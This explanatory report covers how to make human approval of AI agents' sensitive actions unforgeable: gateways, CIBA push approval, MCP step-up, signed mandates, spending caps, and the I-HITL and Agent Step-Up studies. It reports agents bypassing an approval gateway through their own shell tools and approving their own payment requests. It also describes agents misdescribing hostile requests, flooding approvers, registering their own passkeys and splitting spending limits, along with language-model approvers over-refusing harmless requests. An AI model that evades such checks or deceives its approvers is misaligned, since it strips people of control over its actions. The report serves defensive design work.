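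The gateway has to be the only way to the database. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. In tests with two agent programs, the model bypassed the gateway and carried out the sensitive action with the program's built-in shell, file and web tools. The shop therefore has to remove database passwords from the agent's machine and disable any tool that offers another route to the database.

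Kodathala also tested the gateway on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public set of attacks on agents. It blocked all seven malicious calls the agents made, but it also refused one legitimate payment to a new payee. His gateway can only allow or deny each call. One that could also pause and ask the customer might have let that payment through after one prompt.

### Backchannel requests and what they carry

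The login server can contact the engineer in step 4 through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard for push approval. Because the client names the person to the login server directly, she needs no browser session with the client. The gateway's request looks like this, without the usual encoding and the gateway's own credentials:

```
POST /backchannel HTTP/1.1
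Host: login.example

scope=openid&login_hint=engineer@shop.example
&binding_message=Delete 18204 orders K7Q2
&acr_values=urn:example:verified-passkey
&requested_expiry=600
&authorization_details=[{"type":"database_change",
  "locations":["https://gateway.example/shop-production"],
  "actions":["delete"],"max_rows":18204,
  "statement_sha256":"9f2c..."}]
```

The login server returns a request number and sends the prompt to her phone. The gateway then polls the login server for the result every few seconds, as a television does in the device code flow, or waits for the server to notify it. After she approves, the gateway receives an access token.

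CIBA's binding message is a short text shown to the person approving a request. It is meant to appear on both devices, so that a customer at a shop counter, for example, can see the same code on the till and on her phone. An agent on a rented server has no screen she can see, so the message has to make sense by itself. Despite its name, the message doesn't bind the approval to a particular action. If the server issues an ordinary token, the agent can do anything the token's permissions cover, regardless of the message's wording.

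Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an internet standard that Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell published in 2023, defines the `authorization_details` field. An ordinary OAuth permission is a word such as `payroll`, but this field holds structured data that describes more precisely what the client may do. Each entry must have a type, and the parties agree on the other fields for that type. The server returns the approved details with the token, so the gateway can compare them with the statement it is about to run.

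The server should write the prompt from these details. If the agent could supply the binding message itself, it could describe the deletion as "Clean up test data", and the engineer would approve text that doesn't match the operation.

Agents also take away a clue that people use to recognise fraudulent prompts. A bank customer who hasn't ordered a payment has reason to refuse a prompt to approve one. An engineer supervising an agent expects prompts for requests she didn't start, so she can't treat a prompt as suspicious for that reason alone.

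### Step-up in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common interface between AI programs and tools. The program that runs the agent is the client, and it reaches each tool through an MCP server. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, has a "step-up authorization flow" that the client uses to request more permissions, but it does not require a more recent login.

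Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that receives a token without the necessary permission should refuse with status 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and list the permissions the operation needs. The client should then request a new token that combines the old and new permissions, to keep the access it already had. Permissions therefore accumulate over a long session, and an agent that needed permission to delete one file at 10:00 may still hold it at 16:00.

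The MCP authorization specification doesn't adopt RFC 9470, the standard that lets an API demand a recent login. WorkOS notes that the specification includes none of the RFC's terms, such as `max_age`. If a user gave an agent administrator permission three hours ago, the server has no standard MCP message for requiring her to log in again before the agent deletes a database. The authorization rules are also optional, and servers that communicate with a client through a local process should instead take their credentials from the computer's environment.

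Some clients don't support even the permission flow. In *MCP step-up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, one user of the Cursor coding tool reported in February 2026 that his version offered no way to grant more access during a session, so he had to log out and start again. In *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), WorkOS states that very few clients respond to a demand for a fresher login. It says most would pass the demand to the model as an ordinary error, and the model might then try another tool. WorkOS gives no count, and its own login endpoint for MCP clients didn't document `max_age` either.

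MCP servers can instead use a feature called elicitation. In form mode, the client collects the user's answer and returns it to the server. In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page outside the client. According to Vercel, a web hosting company, the specification bars servers from asking for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials in form mode. Only URL mode therefore suits a passkey approval. However, Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids servers to use a mode that the client hasn't declared, and a client that declares elicitation without naming a mode supports only forms.

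In WorkOS's workaround, the server returns an ordinary text result with a link to an approval page and an instruction for the agent to wait and not retry. The user opens the link, logs in again if her login is too old, reads the operation and approves it. The agent then repeats the call with the approval's number. The server accepts the call only if the approval is unused, less than five minutes old, and for the same user, tool and arguments.

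The sample code can treat different arguments as identical. Before hashing them, it keeps only the fields whose names appear at the top level, and JavaScript applies that filter at every depth. This works for a single environment ID, as in WorkOS's example. But if a tool takes `{"target":{"database":"staging"}}`, the code hashes `{"target":{}}`, just as it does for `production`, so an approval for the test database would also be valid for the live one. Hashing a canonical form that includes every nested field prevents this.

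### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design

In March 2026, IBM, the login company Auth0 and Yubico presented a combined product for approving agents' actions. According to a Yubico post co-written by Naveen Kaul of IBM, IBM's agents propose actions and a policy engine lets routine ones through. For a risky action, Auth0 sends a CIBA request to a named decision maker with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The action goes ahead after the decision maker taps a YubiKey.

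*Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists payments, code deployment, access to sensitive data and approval of new suppliers as intended uses. The parts are sound, and the design puts the policy decision and the approval outside the model. Neither account reports tests or customer results, and all three companies sell parts of the design.

Kaul claims that the tap shows physical presence, can't be replayed, ties the approval to a verified identity and provides non-repudiation. Presence and replay protection follow from how security keys work, but verifying identity also requires a PIN or fingerprint check. Non-repudiation for the transfer would require the key to sign the amount and the payee, and Kaul doesn't say whether it does. If the key signs only an ordinary login, the link to the $500,000 is in Auth0's records, not in the signature. Either way, the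 decision maker has to trust the device that displays the request.

### Signing the limits in advance

Approving each action requires someone to be available whenever the agent needs an answer. With a mandate, the person decides in advance by signing a statement that sets limits, and the agent then acts within those limits without asking.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, covers both arrangements for purchases. When the customer is present, the agent assembles a shopping cart and the merchant signs it to guarantee the goods and the price. The customer then checks and signs it. This signed cart mandate is close to dynamic linking because it covers one exact purchase.

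A customer who won't be present for a purchase signs an intent mandate beforehand. For example, she could authorise her agent to buy two concert tickets for at most €200 when sales open, and set an expiry date. The agent then buys them without asking her. A merchant that is unsure whether its offer fits the mandate can require her to confirm. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the customer was present, so they can treat purchases made in her absence differently.

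A signed cart is evidence that she approved these tickets at this price. A signed intent shows only what she allowed, and the agent may have understood "good seats" differently. If she disputes the purchase, she can easily prove that the agent spent more than €200, but she would have trouble proving that it misinterpreted her request.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, applies mandates to services in general. It is a program that runs apart from the agent and keeps a separate key for each service in the computer's security hardware. To give an agent access, a person signs a mandate with her passkey. The mandate lists the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time, and it states whether the agent may delegate.

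For each request, the Agent Authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record with two flags, which replace a passkey's presence and verification flags. The first shows that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the second that a person approved this specific action. When the second flag is set, the record includes that person's passkey signature over its hash. A service could accept the first flag for reading a file and require the second for deleting one.

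The software that launches the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey, so a deceived agent can't obtain a signature for a fake site. The agent can still misuse the services the mandate permits.

Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation and reports no measurements. He thinks the design would have blocked Shai-Hulud, because publishing would need a person's approval and stolen credentials wouldn't work on another machine. This is his own judgement from the incident reports, though npm's staging also relies on a person's approval. He also concedes that most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check.

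Standards bodies are working on the same problem. Ganesan reports that the FIDO Alliance has formed working groups on authentication by agents and delegation for commerce, and that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has published a concept paper and a summary of comments on agent identity. The OpenID Foundation published a white paper on identity management for agents in October 2025. Its finished Shared Signals standards let one service notify another when it revokes an account, and Ganesan uses them to destroy an agent's keys when an employer withdraws access. Several internet drafts on agent identity, including one from an IETF working group, were still unfinished in November 2026. A company building a gate at the end of 2026 therefore has to combine general login standards with its own rules.

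### What each limit costs in prompts

Suppose a company's purchasing agent makes 200 payments in a 30-day month. Of these, 180 are for €50 or less and total €3,600, spread evenly over the month. The other 20 are larger. For each rule, the table shows the number of prompts, including the one to sign the mandate, and how much a hijacked agent could spend before anyone has to approve anything.

| Rule | Prompts a month | Most a hijacked agent can spend without approval |
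|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 200 | Nothing |
| Monthly mandate, at most €50 per payment | 21 | No limit, in payments of €50 |
| The same, with a total of €4,000 a month | 21 | €4,000 |
| The same, with a further total of €200 a day | 21 | €200 a day |
| The same, but the mandate expires after a week | 25 | €200 a day, for at most a week |

A cap on each payment removes most of the prompts but doesn't limit the loss, because an attacker can repeat small payments. The totals limit the loss and add no prompts as long as they are above normal spending. If the company sets the daily total at €120, its average daily spending, any busier day will produce extra prompts.

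Expiry protects against forgotten mandates. A weekly mandate requires four more signatures a month and ends an abandoned agent's access within seven days. Signing the same mandate every week could become a habit, and a daily expiry would probably make the signature less meaningful.

If a service resets the daily total at midnight, an attacker can spend €200 at 23:55 and another €200 at 00:05. Counting spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

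Two simultaneous payments can also exceed a spending limit. If the agent has spent €150 and sends two payments of €40 at once, each check calculates a total of €190 and passes, but the real total is €230. *Provable Authority* (2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, describes a protocol that avoids this by reserving the amount in one indivisible step before authorising the payment. The second payment would then bring the total to €230, so it needs approval. The protocol also requires a person to approve a new payee or an irreversible payment method.

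Agents may pass parts of a task to other agents. In Ganesan's design, the second agent's mandate can't include services or actions that the first one lacks, last longer, or accept weaker protection for its keys. The user isn't prompted again if the original mandate allows delegation. Ganesan's mandates have no spending totals, and these rules wouldn't be enough to enforce them. If an agent with a limit of €200 a day gives two helpers the same limit, neither exceeds the original mandate, but together they can spend €400 a day. To prevent this, the helpers have to draw on one shared total, or the first agent has to divide its limit between them.

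Caps work for payments because amounts can be added together and a small loss is tolerable. A limit on the number of deleted rows is much less useful, since one row may hold the only copy of a contract. The shop could let its agent change a test database freely under a week-long mandate and still require the engineer's approval for each deletion in production. If the agent proposes two such deletions a week, she has about 100 prompts a year to read. If it proposes 50 a day, she will probably approve them as readily as programmers approve their coding tools' commands, so the shop should have the agent combine them into one change for her to review.

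## How to tell the person's approval from the agent's

When the engineer at the online shop approves the deletion of 18,204 orders, the gateway receives a signature from her phone. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose in *Approve What, Exactly?* that such an approval protects an agent's action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the operation that executes.

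Many common approvals fail half of this test. If an agent asks "Shall I continue?" in its own chat window, any program that can write in that window can answer. A one-time code on the engineer's phone comes from outside the agent but doesn't specify an operation, so it would also work for a different deletion. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents sometimes approved their own requests in tests of a commercial payment wallet.

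### Why one machine isn't enough

I-HITL stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning a human approval step that the agent can't remove. Breckenridge and colleagues analyse it mathematically with three parties: a person, the machine she works on, and a service that carries out the operation. They assume that the agent controls everything on the machine, including the screen and the keyboard, and that the service is honest and out of the agent's reach.

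Under a useful protocol, the service must never accept an operation that the person hasn't seen and approved. It must also accept the operations she has approved, because a service that refused everything would meet the first requirement.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that if everything between a person and a service passes through one machine, no protocol can both accept the person's genuine approvals and reject approvals forged by software on that machine. Suppose an engineer reads a request on her laptop and answers there. In their model, she starts with no secret that the laptop lacks, so her reply depends only on what the laptop displays and whether she agrees. Software on the laptop can therefore work out what she would send if she agreed, and send it without showing her anything. The service receives the same messages as it would after a genuine approval, so it has to accept them.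 Extra confirmation screens and longer codes don't change this, because the software can complete those steps too.

A password the person chose before the agent took over the laptop is secret only until she types it, when the agent learns it. A printed list of one-time codes prevents reuse, but the agent can still submit a code with a different operation from the one she meant to approve.

The proof covers a machine that the agent controls completely, and most agents have less access. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that sandboxes and restricted permissions often work, but consider them a weak foundation for an approval step because agents have escaped from sandboxes before.

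### Two conditions for a trusted device

The remedy is a device that the agent doesn't control. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that such a device makes a secure protocol possible if and only if its links to the person and to the service each meet a condition:

| Link | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Person and device | The device can show her something the agent can't read, or she can answer it in a way the agent can't fake | The agent can answer the device in her place |
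| Service and device | The service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge | The agent can pose as the device |

A screen that the agent can't read is enough to secure the link between a person and their device. Suppose the engineer's device displays "Delete 18,204 orders" with a random code, and she types the code into her laptop. The laptop passes the code back to the device, which signs the operation it stored with that code. The agent can't learn the code until she types it, and the code authorizes only the deletion she read. If the agent displays a false request with an invented code, the device has no record of that code and signs nothing. The proof assumes that nobody can guess a code, so a real device needs long codes or a limit on attempts.

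A button that only a finger can press shows that the person agreed to something, but the agent may have displayed a harmless request while the device was about to sign a different one. The device therefore also needs a screen that the agent can't imitate. If the person types the operation into the device herself, as with some bank card readers, its keypad is enough.

The service relies on the device's key to link an approval to the engineer's device. When a device enrols, the service receives a public key and must verify that the matching private key is in the engineer's device, not in the agent's software. It can do this by checking the manufacturer's attestation.

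### Honest owners and owners who delegate

Some people would like the agent to approve operations for them. An engineer might be tired of being woken at night, or want to be able to blame the agent later. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol weak if it works only when the person is honest, and strong if it still works when she tries to have the agent approve for her.

The difference lies in whether the owner can copy the key out of the device:

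| Key in the device | Honest owner | Owner who wants to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Without attestation | Fails | Fails |
| With attestation, but the owner can copy it | Passes | Fails |
| With attestation, and nobody can copy it | Passes | Passes |

If the owner can copy the key, she can load it into software that the agent runs, and the service can't distinguish the agent's signatures from hers. A merely weak protocol therefore protects an honest owner from a rogue agent, but it doesn't give an employer or an auditor evidence that she approved anything.

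### Which devices pass

Breckenridge and colleagues rated existing devices by what a service can verify about them. A "yes" for the screen means the agent can't imitate it, and a "yes" for the input means the agent can't operate it.

| Method | Screen | Input | Attested key | Key that can't be copied | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
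| Ledger hardware wallets, with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X, with a key from the owner's recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Countersign, a phone app by Breckenridge and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| World, an identity app | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
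| Push-approval app | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| Authenticator app with one-time codes | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | No | No | No | No | Neither |

A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps cryptocurrency keys off the owner's computer. The same hardware can be strong or weak, as the two Ledger ratings show. Owners usually want a recovery phrase so they can restore their money if the device breaks, but anyone with the phrase can recreate the key elsewhere. The strong rating describes what the hardware could support with a different key and an app written for the purpose, not what Ledger's current apps do.

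A plain security key protects its private key very well and has a button that software can't press. It fails because the owner has to read the request on the computer.

For push approval, Breckenridge and colleagues examined Duo, which lets a company send a request to approve any action to an employee's phone. They assumed in Duo's favour that the app signs what it displays and requires a fingerprint or face. Duo still fails, because enrolment relies on an activation code that the agent may be able to see, and the company has no evidence that the key is in a real phone. A company that trusts Duo to check all this could reach the strong rating on Android, but it would have only Duo's word that someone approved, with no signature to show an outsider.

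One-time codes fail on both links. The app never displays the operation, and the agent may be able to read the secret that generates the codes, because the computer's screen shows it as a QR code for the phone to scan. World, which gives people a digital credential after an iris scan, falls short because software can imitate the tap that ordinarily confirms a request. A draft change to its specification would let a service check that the phone performed a biometric test, which could raise World's rating for actions that the service has registered in advance.

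The researchers rated their own app by their own criteria and had to judge closed-source apps such as Duo and World partly from documentation. They gave reasons for each rating that are specific enough for others to check.

### Countersign and its limits

Countersign shows that an ordinary phone can meet both conditions. The service sends the operation to the app, the app displays it, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or face. The phone's secure hardware then signs the exact text on the screen. During enrolment, the service checks that the key came from secure hardware and that the app is genuine. The core code is about 800 lines for the service and 150 for each phone app.

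The guarantee depends heavily on the phone's operating system, which draws the approval screen and keeps other apps from covering it. Android Protected Confirmation would have removed this dependence, but Google has withdrawn it.

On Android, the service can ask Google for a fresh verdict on the phone's condition with every approval, although it may miss an intrusion that happened after the phone last started. Apple's evidence about the phone dates from enrolment and doesn't show whether the owner has removed the phone's built-in restrictions. Android's secure hardware also reports that the key requires a biometric for each use, while on an iPhone the service has to rely on the app for this information.

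Breckenridge and colleagues haven't built a recovery process. A strong protocol must prevent the owner from copying the key, so losing a phone usually means enrolling a new one. Approvals from the new phone are then only as trustworthy as that enrolment.

Their analysis also leaves some questions to the service, such as which operations need approval and whether a harmless series of approvals could do damage in a different order. It assumes that the agent can't physically press a button, though a determined owner could build a machine to do so. Protecting files on the agent's own machine would require a separate, isolated service to hold them, because otherwise nothing outside the agent's control could check the approval.

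### The Agent Step-Up design

Kodathala's earlier gateway, aiAuthZ, could only allow or deny an agent's request. Agent Step-Up, which Kodathala and colleagues published as a preprint in October 2026, adds a way to pause and ask a person. They define seven properties that an approval needs:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer or reuse the approval |
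| Effect binding | The operation that runs is the one the person's device signed |
| Single use | The approval expires, and allows at most one execution |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code writes the approval card, apart from a marked box for the agent's explanation |
| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the person's public key can check the signature |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the person approved, within its limits |
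| Flood resistance | The agent can't obtain approval by sending many requests |

Agent Step-Up works much like the shop's gateway, using a passkey signature over the stored request. It generates a card from that request, listing every recipient in the title and making invisible characters visible. The agent's own explanation appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

A user can also choose to allow similar requests. Like a mandate, this permission has a spending cap, a limit on uses and an expiry time. It never extends to a new recipient or account.

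The design depends on closed enrolment. If a gateway let anyone register an account's first passkey, an agent could register its own and use it to approve its requests. To register the first passkey, Agent Step-Up requires a one-time token that the user receives through a channel the agent can't reach. In Breckenridge and colleagues' terms, the token is a secret that the service sends to the device, so it can meet the service's condition without attestation. This works only if the user is honest, because a user who wanted to delegate could give the token to the agent. By that reasoning, this enrolment method can support a weak protocol but not a strong one.

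### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked a model of their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. In the model, the agent chooses every request, writes every explanation and sees all the signatures. They tested 53 statements about Agent Step-Up and several weaker designs, and each came out true or false as they had expected. The proof rests on three assumptions:

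- The person decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Enrolment is closed.
- The page that asks for the passkey displays the same operation that the phone signs.

An approval can't run twice even if all three assumptions fail. If only closed enrolment holds, a valid signature shows that the user's phone signed that exact operation. An execution shows that the person approved it only if all three hold. When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found a way around the approval.

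The first assumption is about human behaviour, which a protocol checker can't test. The last arises because a passkey authenticator doesn't display what it signs. The model also omits free-text fields that a standing permission leaves open, such as the body of an email.

### What the measurements found

The researchers then ran attacks against a working gateway, with simulated approvers in place of people. In one set of tests, they used the AgentDojo attacks to create 609 combinations of a user's task and a hostile request. In the misdescription tests, the agent described the hostile request as the one the user expected.

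| Situation | Comparison design | Success of hostile request there | Success with Agent Step-Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the operation after approval | Approval not tied to an operation | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The agent misdescribes the request, and the approver checks the card against the task | The agent writes the card | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| The agent misdescribes the request, and the approver believes the agent's text | The agent writes the card | 0.54 | 0.54 |
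| The agent sends a flood of requests | No limits on requests | 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.60 |

The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 is a best case, because that simulated approver compared the whole card with the task and never overlooked a difference. The remaining 3% were operations that the gateway's rules allowed without approval. The 609 combinations came from only 26 hostile tasks, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.42 to 0.65 and 0.00 to 0.11, but they do not overlap.

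The advantage disappeared for an approver who believed the agent's text, because the explanation was still on the card. Removing the explanation cut the success rate to 0.05. The explanation may help someone understand an unfamiliar request, but these results support leaving it off the card for a high-stakes operation.

The amount of detail on the card also matters. A card with only the payee and amount let through 20% of hostile requests, compared with 6% for the full card, in a test with a simulated approver who sometimes missed small differences and an agent that described its requests honestly. The payee and amount are the only details that European payment law requires the customer to know. They describe most of a bank transfer, but they leave out the text and recipients of an email.

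Agent Step-Up allows one pending card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. These limits on flooding gave the agent fewer chances to get a request approved but did not make each approval more reliable. The simulated approver still accepted a hostile request in about half of the sessions.

The researchers also modelled habituation by making approval more likely with each prompt in a session. Hostile requests succeeded in 62% of sessions with no prompts, 35% with a prompt for everything, and 31% with prompts only for payment amounts and new payees. In the last case, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from operations that no longer triggered a prompt. The ranking changed when the researchers adjusted the assumed rate of fatigue, so a company can't use these numbers to decide how many prompts to use.

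Some AI tools send approval requests to another language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies 23 hostile requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly unusual. The models refused 30% of the hostile requests when they read only the agent's description and 98% with the trusted card, and every model improved. Unlike the simulated believer, they did about as well whether or not the card included the agent's explanation.

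The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they read only the description. Much of this came from placeholder text in the test messages, which the models gave as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

Because hostile requests are rare, most refusals would be false alarms, as with risk scores at login. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, a model that refuses 16% of harmless requests will refuse about 160 of them for each attack, and one that refuses 2% will refuse about 20. Ordinary requests should cause fewer false refusals than the unusual ones in the test. A model can screen requests before a person sees them, but its decision is not evidence that the person approved them.

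The study had no human participants. The simulated approvers' error rates are assumptions, and the language models' results don't show how often people would notice a misleading request. Ganesan also says user studies are needed to find out whether people review his Agent Authenticator's prompts carefully.

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten widely used toolkits for building agents. In four of the eight cases they could test, an operation could change after a person had approved it. Based on the documentation and code, none of the toolkits produced a signed record that an outsider could verify. Developers can add these protections, but the standard approval pause doesn't include them.

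### Whether a second device is necessary

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the phone over a confirmation window that trusted code drew on the agent's own computer from the same stored request. The two gave the same result in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 other comparisons. The three differences arose because only the phone version had an option to allow similar requests.

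This is consistent with the proof that a trusted device is necessary, because the proof concerns a machine on which the agent controls everything. In the experiments, the agent could lie about its request but couldn't redraw the confirmation window or click its button, so the window was outside its control. Breckenridge and colleagues allow for this case, because their trusted device can be secure hardware inside the same computer.

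The choice therefore depends on what the agent can reach. A browser agent that can't act outside its own tab may be safe to use with a confirmation window drawn by the operating system. An agent that runs commands on the engineer's laptop needs a separate approval device, because a single flaw in the laptop's protection could let the agent control the window too. Kodathala and colleagues also recommend a phone when someone may later have to prove the approval to a third party.

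Approving on a phone doesn't help tell the person from the agent if the agent runs there as well. Agents that operate phone apps often use accessibility services, which can read the screen and tap buttons. Countersign therefore uses a biometric instead of a tap, because the sensor sends its reading to secure hardware that other apps can't control.

### Which person approved

The theorem covers one person and one device, so it doesn't establish who the person is. The service has to learn that at enrolment. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling the device from a session that the user opened before the agent had access to her machine, or having the device collect a biometric that the service can check.

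In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais separates four claims that products often merge: somebody touched a device, the device recognised an enrolled user, a living person was in front of the sensor, and that person confirmed the details of the action. The flags in a passkey response cover only the first two.

Even a strong protocol guarantees only that a human approved, so the engineer can still hand her phone to a colleague to approve for her. Breckenridge and colleagues say that only a biometric check on every approval would prevent this. The phone's own check is not quite enough, because the engineer may have enrolled the colleague's fingerprint too.

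A service can reduce this risk by comparing a live face with a picture it already holds. Biometric Update's *iProov brings liveness proof to AI agent authorization with HAPS implementation* describes a product that requires a live face check for each high-risk action and links the result to that action. iProov's chief executive correctly says that agents will never have faces, but an agent could still use a deepfake.

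Other products tie the approval to an already verified identity. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that Hypr sends sensitive requests to a named supervisor, who approves them with a passkey. Proof uses a hardware-protected key to sign evidence linking a person's verified identity to the terms she approved. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the article gives no test results.

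How much of this a company needs depends on how much harm a handover could cause. A colleague's approval may be acceptable for deleting old orders if the colleague is also authorised. A prescription for a controlled drug is different because the law restricts who may sign it.

### What an approval record can prove

If the engineer denies having approved a deletion, she can say that the agent had a copy of her key, and under a weak protocol the company can't prove otherwise. A strong protocol produces a signature showing that a person used her device to approve that deletion, though she can still say that it was somebody else or that she didn't read the request.

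Breckenridge and colleagues see a use for this in regulation. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems but doesn't specify how a company should prove that oversight took place. A strong protocol could supply evidence that a human approved an action, though not that the human paid attention.

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky recommends that the record identify the agent, the limits of its authority, the person, the version of the request she saw, and her decision. He advises against automatically keeping raw biometric images. He also suggests a drill in which an agent presents a convincing purchase and then changes one of its terms, to measure whether employees notice. This would produce some of the human data that the Agent Step-Up study lacks.

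The record also has to be protected against editing. In Ganesan's unbuilt design, the Agent Authenticator signs an entry for every action it allows or refuses, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The services it contacts receive the latest hash, so they can detect later changes to the record. An administrator could still switch the recorder off, but this would leave a visible gap.

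Better evidence that the engineer approved a request makes it easier to hold her responsible, which is fair only if she had a real chance to judge it. If a company sends her 50 requests a day and keeps only her signatures, it can prove that she approved a mistake but has no record of the conditions under which she approved it. If it also records the approval card she saw, how long it was open and how many others she answered that day, an investigator can consider whether the company's approval process contributed to the mistake.
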